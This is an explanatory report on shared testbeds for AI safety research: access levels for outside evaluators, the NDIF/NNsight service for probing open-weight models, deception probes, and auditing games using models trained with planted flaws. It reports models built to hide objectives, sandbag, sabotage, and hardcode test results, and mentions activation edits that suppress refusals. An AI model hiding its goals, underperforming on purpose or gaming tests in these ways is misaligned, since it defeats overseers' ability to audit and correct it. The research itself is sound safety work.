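# Shared External Testbeds for Evaluating AI Safety Methods on Production Models

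## What a shared testbed is and what it must copy

A shared external testbed for AI safety is a facility where several teams from outside an AI company test the same model under the same conditions, separately from the service the company's customers use. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies keep their most capable models on their own servers, and the public reaches them through a website, an app or a paid connection. Outside researchers can ask such a model questions, but most cannot look inside it, retrain it or put a new safeguard in front of it. A testbed is meant to let them do these things.

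The word "testbed" is also used more broadly. The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses it for research computers of various sizes on which it tries out new hardware and software. The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill to set up testbeds for developing ways to measure the AI systems that federal agencies use, defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools or technologies. Replicability matters here because if two teams try two detectors on two different models, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the detectors or from the models.

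A safety method is any technique meant to prevent, detect or reduce harmful behaviour by a model, such as a filter, a detector or a change to training. A production model is one that answers real users. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Customers use the weights only as part of a served system, which is the production model together with its instructions, filters, tools, serving software and hardware. A test copy is a separate running instance of a model, which researchers use but customers do not.

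Suppose a university team has built a probe to flag deceptive answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The team trained its probe on a small open-weight model and wants to know whether it would work on a model that millions of people use.

### Three questions a test might answer

Some tests measure the most harm a model could do, for instance how far it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes work of this kind, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about one capability. These evaluators generally want the safeguards off, because safeguards can hide what a model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

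To measure how well a safety method works, testers run the same model on the same inputs with and without the method, then score the results against cases where they already know the right verdict. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers in the United States and Britain access to models, classifiers and training data partly for this purpose, and that the researchers assessed how well the systems held up against attack.

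Whether the served system is safe is a third question, because the answer depends on all the parts together and on how people use them. The university team might find that its probe catches nearly every lie on a test copy, but the service could still be unsafe because the company set the alarm threshold so high that the probe hardly ever fires, or because the harm arises in a tool that the probe does not monitor. Conversely, if the model seldom deceives anyone, the service may look safe even with a useless probe. A shared testbed mainly helps answer the question about methods, and a good score there does not settle the other two.

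### The layers of a served system

A test copy can match the served system in some layers and lack others.

| Layer | What it is | What a test copy may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of the model | The current version: the copy may run an older one, or a different open-weight model |
| Instructions | The system prompt, a text that the operator places before each conversation | The real prompt, unless the developer discloses it |
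| Filters | Separate classifiers that screen what goes in and what comes out | All of them, if the developer switches them off for testers |
| Tools | Search, files and code execution, plus the scaffolding, a program that leads the model through many steps | Live tools; testers may have only imitations |
| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the model, with settings such as the degree of randomness in its answers | The same settings, software or chips |
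| User traffic | The conversations that real people bring | Any real conversations at all |

User traffic is an input to the system rather than part of it, but a test without it can go just as wrong. How much each missing part matters depends on the method. A filter outside the model doesn't change the activations, so the probe team could do without it for a first test. The system prompt is harder to leave out, because activations depend on all the text the model has read so far, and a page of instructions at the start can shift the numbers that the probe reads. The tools matter if the team wants to catch an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) misreporting what it has done. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can change performance considerably even when the weights stay the same.

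### Why outsiders do not test on the live service

Testing on the service itself would get every layer right, but the probe team would have to let the probe block answers to paying customers, and each false alarm would deny someone a correct answer. To count the lies the probe misses, the team would have to provoke lies that real people might act on. The team would also have to read strangers' conversations.

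*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, describes how the terms of use of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often forbade the kinds of testing that expose flaws, and how companies could enforce them by suspending accounts. A researcher who depends on an account for other work has reason to avoid such testing even if no company ever sues. The paper proposed a legal safe harbour (a promise not to sue good-faith researchers) and a technical one (a promise not to cut them off). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting these protections in March 2024. OpenAI extended its protections to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal, but according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

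Even with permission, an outsider cannot attach a classifier to the inner layers of a live model, or change the model for one experiment without changing it for the customers who share it. The outsider also cannot count on repeating a run, because the company may replace the model or edit the system prompt from one day to the next. Even testers whom companies invite in before a release often share a single connection with a cap on requests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so they cannot run large evaluations in the time they have.

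### What researchers asked for in 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) was an early attempt to find out what access outside researchers need. Bucknall and Trager classified the model access used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five categories: sampling from a model (sending prompts and collecting answers), fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining background material such as training data or earlier versions.

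Researchers' affiliation made a large difference to which models they used. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models that the researchers or their organisation had built. Of 18 academic papers, one did, while ten used open-weight models and five used an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to a model. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, relied on an API alone. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, so the sample leans towards work done inside companies, but the interviews also suggest that affiliation affects access. Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all of them mainly academics, said that a lack of suitable access could decide whether a project went ahead. Some researchers who did get access did not know enough about the model they were using. One author based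 an explanation on the assumption that a model had received a certain kind of training from human feedback, and learned after publication that it had not.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs". These would show researchers which model they were using, keep old versions available after new releases, provide the model's scores for each possible next word, allow fine-tuning, and offer families of related models for comparison. A developer could run such a service in parallel with the one for paying customers, in effect as a test copy, which might be preferable if heavy security would slow down the commercial service. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also called for clear and stable versions, and for an independent body to mediate access.

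The study's 2023 core list did not include activations. Interviewees thought that interpretability needed them, but one said that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. This part of the study is now out of date. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with roughly 400 billion weights.

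### What the probe team needs

**Activations.** In its simplest form, a probe is a logistic regression. Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The probe computes σ(*w·h* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score above some threshold raises a flag. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. They often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's reply once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and take the difference between the two probe scores. The team therefore also needs to prefill, which means writing part of the model's side of the conversation. A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* lists prefilling, internals and fine-tuning among the things that matter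 more for studying models than for using them.

The team may not need to see the activations. Bucknall and Trager observe that researchers can train a probe without viewing the exact activation values. A host could run the team's code next to the model and return only the scores.

**Labelled cases.** Testers can score the probe only if they know which answers were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be trying to mislead her, or it may only have learned a reflex. A model told to play a liar may only be acting out the role. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of this problem by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. They assembled 163,016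 labelled transcripts this way. Most of their cases can be labelled from the transcript itself, for example when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. For other lies, a tester has to know how the model was trained or compare its answers with and without pressure to lie.

A testbed probably also needs more than one kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that simple probes rely on spurious cues and flag honest answers, and that matching the probe to the type of deception offered a larger potential gain than using a single universal probe.

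A shared testbed needs **realistic traffic**, because a team must know how its probe behaves on the ordinary questions that make up most of a service's work. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their data are largely artificial. One of their 28 groups of transcripts starts from general chat data, and the rest come from fairly simple evaluations or from settings unlike the deployment of a frontier model. The model may also recognise artificial tests as tests and change its behaviour.

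Runs on a shared testbed must be repeatable. The team needs the same weights, prompt and settings next month as today, and so does any rival team that wants to compare its probe with the first team's.

A public chat window supplies almost none of this. It returns text but no activations. The user has to type by hand and cannot write the model's replies, see other people's conversations or control when the model changes. The system prompt is usually hidden too. The team could slowly collect and label some lies this way, and a commercial API would at least let them automate the typing.

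Some researchers work around the missing activations by using another model as a stand-in. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Google's closed Gemini model acting as an agent through the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash and ran probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the offending transcripts at a threshold set for 2% false alarms. This result is useful, but it concerns what GLM computes while reading Gemini's words. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a case where a stand-in would fail. They took two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, in transcripts of identical structure. A probe on each model's own activations separated the two almost perfectly. A stand-in would have little basis for telling them apart, because it would read much the same text from both.

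### Access levels

Developers differ in how much of this they grant, and until recently there was no common way to describe it. Charnock and colleagues proposed one in January 2026. They distinguish black-box access (seeing only outputs), grey-box access (seeing some internal signals) and white-box access (seeing and changing the internals). They combine these with how much information and time testers get to define three access levels, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

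| Level | Access to the model | Information on deployment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | API, several saved versions, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, list of tools and permissions | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, choice of sampling method, probabilities of output tokens, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, inference settings | At least 20 business days |
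| AL3, white-box | Full access to activations, gradients and filters; fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function (the formula that training minimises) | Design of the scaffolding | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but the same permissions determine which safety methods a team can try. At AL1, it can test a monitor that reads the model's answers and written reasoning, test protective instructions, or measure what the developer's filters add by switching them off. At AL2, it can also make changes to training that need only new data, and use detectors based on token probabilities. The probe team could build a crude lie detector at this level by asking the model whether it told the truth and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which Hollinsworth and colleagues use as a baseline. Methods that alter activations, train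 against a new loss function or examine a filter separately from the model require AL3.

The access level a probe needs is less clear than the table suggests. In their general overview, Charnock and colleagues count observing activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 omits it, and activations first appear at AL3. A team that only wants to read activations may therefore have to request the same level as one that wants to modify the model. That seems too strict if the host can run the probe and return scores, or run it in a secure enclave (hardware that isolates a computation).

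Charnock and colleagues also tie the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access. They equate AL1 with the code's "best practice", AL2 with its "state of the art" and AL3 with "more innovative" processes, but grant that the code can be read in other ways. The fit is open to doubt, partly because the commitments quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) list activations and gradients as examples of adequate access. Practice was well short of that in January 2026, when, according to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research lab, would use its interpretability platform on OpenAI's internal models, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look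 independent at all* (2026) found the terms vague.

Even AL3 would leave the university team short of two things on its list. No level guarantees lasting access to the same version, which Charnock and colleagues argue testers need to replicate results. The levels also don't include users' conversations. Mozilla had suggested crowdsourcing as one source of usage data, which would at least give the team questions that real people had asked.

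## The National Deep Inference Fabric: one hosted model for many researchers

If the university team is willing to use an open-weight model, it can already get activations and a model that stays the same. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps large open-weight models loaded on a supercomputer and lets researchers run experiments inside them for free. "Inference" here means running a trained model. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

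### Why downloading the weights is not enough

Few university groups can run the largest open-weight models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes of memory. A high-end graphics processor (GPU) in a well-equipped laboratory holds about 80 gigabytes, so a group would need at least eleven, usually spread over more than one machine. It would also have to fit its experiment into the code that coordinates the GPUs.

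Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for the effects of this barrier in published research. They started from the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research and kept the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight language models. For each paper they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40%. Only a small number of papers used models that scored 70% or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

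These figures show that interpretability research lagged behind, but not why. Small models are quick and cheap to experiment on, and good enough for many questions. The paper claims only that engineering barriers may be part of the explanation. The sample comes from a single survey's bibliography, and the team estimated some missing exam scores from models of similar size. The data end in 2024, and some researchers have worked at the larger scale since then. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained deception probes on a model with 397 billion weights.

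### From the researcher's laptop to the model and back

An experiment on NDIF goes through five steps, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe them.

1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight has already downloaded a skeleton of the model, which gives the shape of every layer but contains no weights, so a laptop can handle even a very large model at this stage.
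2. NNsight records the operations in the block without carrying them out. Each becomes a node in an intervention graph, a diagram of which values the experiment reads, what it does with them and where it puts the results. Because the library knows the shapes, it can catch some mistakes at once, such as an attempt to multiply matrices of incompatible sizes.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF. The researcher asks for this with a single setting, `remote=True`. Without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine.
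4. The server passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory. It attaches hooks, small pieces of code that run whenever a chosen layer starts or finishes its work. As the model processes the prompt, the hooks run the researcher's operations between the model's own. If the experiment changes a value, the model carries on with the changed one.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked with the command `.save()`.

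Formally, the model is a graph, C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows that link each value to the operations that use it and each operation to the value it produces. The researcher's code forms a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join the graphs. The getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry the model's values into the researcher's operations, and the setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry the researcher's values back into the model. A probe needs only getters, but an experiment that alters the model's behaviour also needs setters. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run.

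This design separates the experiment from the machine that runs it. A team can store the graph as a file, track its versions and give it to a rival team, which can run exactly the same operations on the same model. For a shared testbed, this may matter more than the hardware savings.

NNsight has changed since the paper. According to *nnsight*, NDIF's page for a later release, the library now captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread. Whenever the code needs a value from the model, the thread pauses until the model has produced it. The researcher still writes a block, marks values to save and submits the job, but must now access layers in the order the model computes them.

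### A worked example

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the method with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They use Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and two sentences for it to complete, one about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum. With a plain run added for comparison, the experiment looks like this:

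```
plain run:
    prompt: "The Louvre is located in the city of"
    save the predicted next word                      -> Paris

changed run:
    read layer 5 at the last token of "The Colosseum"
        in "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
    write those numbers over layer 5
        at the last token of "The Louvre"
    let the model finish its computation
    save the predicted next word                      -> Rome
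```

Both runs use the same Louvre sentence and differ only in one list of numbers in one layer. The change from Paris to Rome therefore shows that those numbers carry information about which building the sentence names, and that the model uses it to choose the city.

The probe team could use the same technique to check its probe. A probe may pick up something that merely tends to accompany lies, such as a nervous tone. If the team copies activations from an honest answer into a dishonest one and the lie disappears, it has better evidence that those activations help produce the lie.

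For an ordinary test, the team would put the trained probe into the block, read the activations at the chosen layers, compute the probe's scores on the server and save one score per answer. The activations would never leave the supercomputer. The team could also train the probe there. The paper sketches code for training a simple probe on the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The code groups many runs into a "session", which goes to the server as a single request. Another sketch trains a small add-on to a model's layers, a light form of fine-tuning.

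### Sharing one loaded model

NDIF loads one copy of each model, and all of its users send requests to that copy. One researcher's edits do not affect another's work because they change only the values passing through the model during a single run, not the stored weights. The server removes the hooks that apply the edits when the run ends. Researchers who want to experiment on the weights work on a separate copy. Each user needs the model developer's permission, which NDIF checks through Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights.

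Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a tool that Anthropic's staff use to inspect large models on a remote cluster. Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. That code could interfere with other people's work, so each researcher needs a separate, expensive copy of the model. An intervention graph is safer because it contains only recorded operations. It is less clear how far this argument applies to the newer library, which runs the researcher's code directly. The server would need another way to restrict that code.

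In the version the paper describes, users share one loaded model, but the server queues their requests and runs the model separately for each. The team simulated between 1 and 100 people sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B at the same time, each with a prompt of at most 24 tokens and a request to save the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. These jobs were tiny, so a team scoring 100,000 long conversations would probably have to wait much longer, or make others wait. The developers planned to combine several users' prompts into one run, with each experiment seeing only its own rows of the data. NDIF's library already separates prompts this way when they come from the same user.

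### Splitting a very large model

A 405-billion-weight model does not fit on one GPU, so NDIF uses tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weight matrices into shards and puts them on different GPUs. The first shard receives the intervention graph and sends it to all the others. The shards wait until all of them have the complete graph, then work on the same layer at the same time.

This creates a problem for a researcher who wants to read that layer, because its full output may not be on any single GPU. NDIF gathers the pieces, runs the researcher's operations on the full output, then splits the result and returns the pieces to the shards. The researcher writes the same code as for a small model. At the end, the first shard collects the saved values and the researcher's computer downloads them.

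### How fast it is

On an ordinary university cluster, a researcher reserves a machine, loads the model and runs the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separately timed the loading and the experiment, which was activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. The times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading on a cluster | Loading on NDIF | Patching on a cluster | Patching on NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
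| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF needs almost no loading time because the model is already in memory. The paper concludes that remote execution saves time for models with 3 billion or more weights, but this can be true only when loading and patching times are combined. Patching alone took longer on NDIF at every size the team tested, because the request and results have to travel over the network.

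How much time NDIF saves a researcher depends on the number of runs. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, NDIF saves about 43 seconds of loading, then loses about 0.38 seconds on each run. After roughly 114 runs in one sitting, a private cluster would be faster overall. A probe team with thousands of transcripts could easily pass that point. The comparison leaves out time spent waiting for a slot on a cluster or in NDIF's queue, and its largest model had 70 billion weights. At 405 billion weights, the timings matter little for most groups, because their alternative to NDIF is not to run the experiment.

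The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers and pass the intermediate results along. Researchers using Petals can change activations only on their own computers, so the activations have to travel to the researcher and back. NDIF instead runs the experiment where the model is hosted. In a test using private copies of both systems on the same hardware, the two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. The network carried about 60 megabytes per second, so a faster connection would presumably shrink the difference.

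### Who pays, who runs it and who gets in

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to set up NDIF. The computer scientist David Bau directs the project with four co-investigators from the same university. NDIF also lists three software engineers and an outreach manager. Its external advisory board has 11 members, all from universities or academic computing centres. No AI company has a seat on the board, which fits a service for studying the companies' models. But NDIF would need the developers' cooperation for closed models, and they have no formal role in the project.

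Sources differ on which computer hosts the service. The original plan was to use DeltaAI, a machine for AI research that was about to open at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, according to the centre's announcement, *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NSF's 2026 progress report on its national AI research programme, *NAIRR at 2 years*, still names DeltaAI. But NDIF's *The Fabric* names Delta, a separate system at the same centre, as the host and mentions two types of GPU, the H200 and the A40. NCSA lists both types among Delta's hardware and describes DeltaAI as a set of 608 chips of another type. The service therefore most likely ran on Delta in 2026.

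Educational and research users can get an account if they have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They log in through CILogin, a service that accepts university accounts. The steps in NDIF's *Get Started* are to install the library and register for a free key, and don't include a research proposal. People outside the US can also install the software, including the server code, on their own hardware. Researchers publish their own results, and NDIF asks them to cite its paper and email NDIF about their publications.

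*Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 in various sizes and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and offers to load other models on demand, including checkpoints (versions saved during training). A June 2026 copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* labels the 8- and 70-billion-weight Llamas "hot" and the 405-billion-weight Llama and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", though the copy is on an unofficial site and deserves some caution. Presumably a hot model stays in memory and a warm one loads when somebody requests it.

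According to the same copy, NDIF's share of Delta is one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each. The eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The largest Llama needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so the two cannot fit in the H200 machine's memory together. If these figures are right, NDIF can keep only one of the largest open models ready at a time.

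NDIF reports that more than 100 universities and laboratories use the software, and the June copy of its home page gives a count of more than 110 published papers. Since NNsight also works on a researcher's own machine, it is unclear from these numbers how many studies relied on the shared computer.

### What the hosted models lack

NDIF gives the probe team more control than any company offers the public. The team can read and change activations, compute gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would affect the output) and choose the system prompt. The team can also repeat a test years later, because open weights do not change after release and anyone can keep a copy.

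NDIF's main weakness is its selection of models. It can host the same weights that companies serve to customers when those weights are open, but it cannot host GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the large models on its pages come from 2024 and early 2025. The Llama versions on the June copy are base models, which predict text but have not been further trained to act as chat assistants. A probe for deceptive answers needs a model that answers questions, so the team would do better with DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss, or would have to ask NDIF to load the chat version of Llama.

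NDIF also hosts the model without the filters and other tools that surround it in a production system, which makes it hard to tell how much the probe would add in practice. Suppose the probe catches 80% of the lies on NDIF. A company would gain a great deal from adding it if its existing filters miss all of those lies, but nothing if they already catch them. The team can build its own filters and tools around the hosted model, but it would have to guess what companies use.

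The service also doesn't provide user traffic. The team can measure the probe's false alarm rate on public collections of conversations, but real customers may write longer and stranger messages. The team must also supply its own labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. Two teams that use the same model on NDIF may therefore get scores that aren't comparable, unless they agree on the data.

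Even so, a bad result on NDIF is useful. If the probe cannot detect lies in a large open-weight model when the team has full access to the internals, a company has little reason to spend time on it. A good result justifies arranging a test on a closed model.

### The same interface on closed models

Researchers can use NNsight without holding a model's weights, so in principle a company could offer the same service for a model whose weights it keeps private. The first version of *NNsight and NDIF* described the architecture as "suitable for commercial deployment". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the idea technically feasible and encourage companies to adopt it.

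In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argues that too few people can study closed models, and that open models cannot be recalled if they turn out to be harmful. He cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer could not withdraw after people used it to make child sexual abuse material. As a middle way, he proposes a network of hosts that all offer the NNsight interface. Some would be equipped to protect closed weights, and others would be neutral third parties, beginning with the NSF service. He presents NDIF as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory use.

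Neutral hosts would help in part because companies that adapt a model with their own data do not want to show that data to a developer that may compete with them. Safety researchers have a similar worry, because a developer that sees their test cases can train its next model to pass them.

A company's first concern would be theft of the weights. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the server. Researchers can do most of their work on the server and download only small results, so a tight limit would hardly affect them. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a host let all its users together download 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the model, giving the host plenty of time to notice. Storing the weights less precisely, at four bits each, would cut this to 50 days.

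The limit also hinders less direct theft. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a list of *n* numbers by a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns. A user who can set the inputs can work out the matrix from *n* well-chosen inputs and their outputs. But each output contains *m* numbers, so the user has to download *n* × *m* numbers, as many as the matrix contains.

Even with a download limit, a competitor could train its own model to imitate the closed one, because this requires far less data than copying the full weights. NNsight's skeleton also reveals the number and size of the model's layers, which companies often keep secret, although a company might publish a simplified skeleton.

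Misuse is harder to deal with. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Someone who can edit activations may be able to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and instructions for building a weapon take up only a few kilobytes. A host would therefore have to vet its users and monitor their activity, which is a much bigger commitment than giving out free keys. Hardware that seals off the weights would not prevent this kind of misuse either.

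Bau's plan also conflicts with a testbed's need for repeatable runs. He sees an advantage in the host being able to update a model automatically when someone discovers a new risk, but researchers couldn't repeat earlier runs if the update replaced the old version. The host could also keep the old version under tighter controls, but it would need more hardware.

Garçon shows that at least one company could build remote access to a model's internals for its own staff. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no company had given outside evaluators such access by January 2026, a year and a half after Bau's memo.

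A company could start by offering only part of the interface. An intervention graph lists every operation before the model runs, so the company could reject any experiment that contains setters and refuse to return raw activations. Checking for setters would be harder with the newer library, which runs code instead of a recorded graph. The probe team could still run its test under these rules, because the test only reads activations and returns one number per answer.

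## Models with planted flaws as a common test for auditing methods

NDIF gives its users a common model, but each team must bring its own test cases. Other researchers have built the test into the model by training a flaw into it, then checking whether auditors find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists use to study processes they cannot easily study in people.

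### Why the right answer has to be known

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model as a whole. Suppose an auditor examines a production model and reports three faults. The developer can check those three, but to score the auditor it would also need the number of faults that the auditor missed:

recall = faults found / faults present

Nobody knows how many flaws a production model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit found. If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no flaws or the method may have failed to detect them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for using model organisms, and adds that confounding variables are hard to control when a flaw has arisen naturally. Anthropic had the same difficulty after its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing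 agents*, Anthropic asks how it could rule out serious problems that the audit had not found.

With a model organism, researchers know what they planted and can measure how often the behaviour appears. They can also include clean models in the test and count how many the auditor wrongly flags as flawed.

### Blind audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, introduced the auditing game. A red team trains a model to have a known problem, and auditors try to find the problem without being told what it is.

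The flaw in the 2025 game concerned reward models, which are programs that imitate human raters and score a model's answers during training. The imitation is imperfect, so a model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, even if people dislike it. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that a person can often interpret.

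Four teams are too few to show which kind of access explained the difference in their results, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and the search through training data were key to finding the objective. An outsider with an ordinary API account has neither, so deeper access probably matters a great deal for a flaw that the model has learned to hide. However, this evidence comes from a single flaw, and Anthropic had also used the test to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

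Later games added clean models, without which an auditor could get perfect recall by accusing every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to pick out models that hid their abilities during tests. The red team gave the clean models odd but harmless habits as decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and accusing all three clean models. After a second phase, in which they could also train the models, they had two of five right.

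An internal test at Anthropic went better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and prepared two benign variants. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and averaging their scores hid clear examples of sabotage. The researcher found these examples by reading the transcripts with the most suspicious scores. The task was easier than the sandbagging game because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

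### AuditBench

Each of these games used only a handful of models. AuditBench has 56, all built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

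There are four models for each behaviour, because the team used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess:

- **Planting.** Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way.
- **Concealment.** The team provoked confessions and rewrote them to remove the admissions. Some models then learned by imitating the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The others also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, with a method called KTO. The KTO models confess less often.

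The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any of the guesses is right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of audited model and tool set, so each overall rate below is based on 896 audits.

| What the agent could use | How it works | Success rate |
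|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sends messages and sets system prompts | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Writes the start of the model's answer, has the model write the user's next message, or has it continue plain text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools, scaffolded | A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results | Text completion 58.0%, user sampling 53.2%, prefilling 51.6% |
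| Petri | Supplies 50 summaries of suspicious conversations from a ready-made auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds numbers to the activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent also tried four other white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into words) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language). Whether the five white-box tools helped depended on how the team had trained the target. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on KTO models.

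The training method also made a large difference to the other tools' success. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

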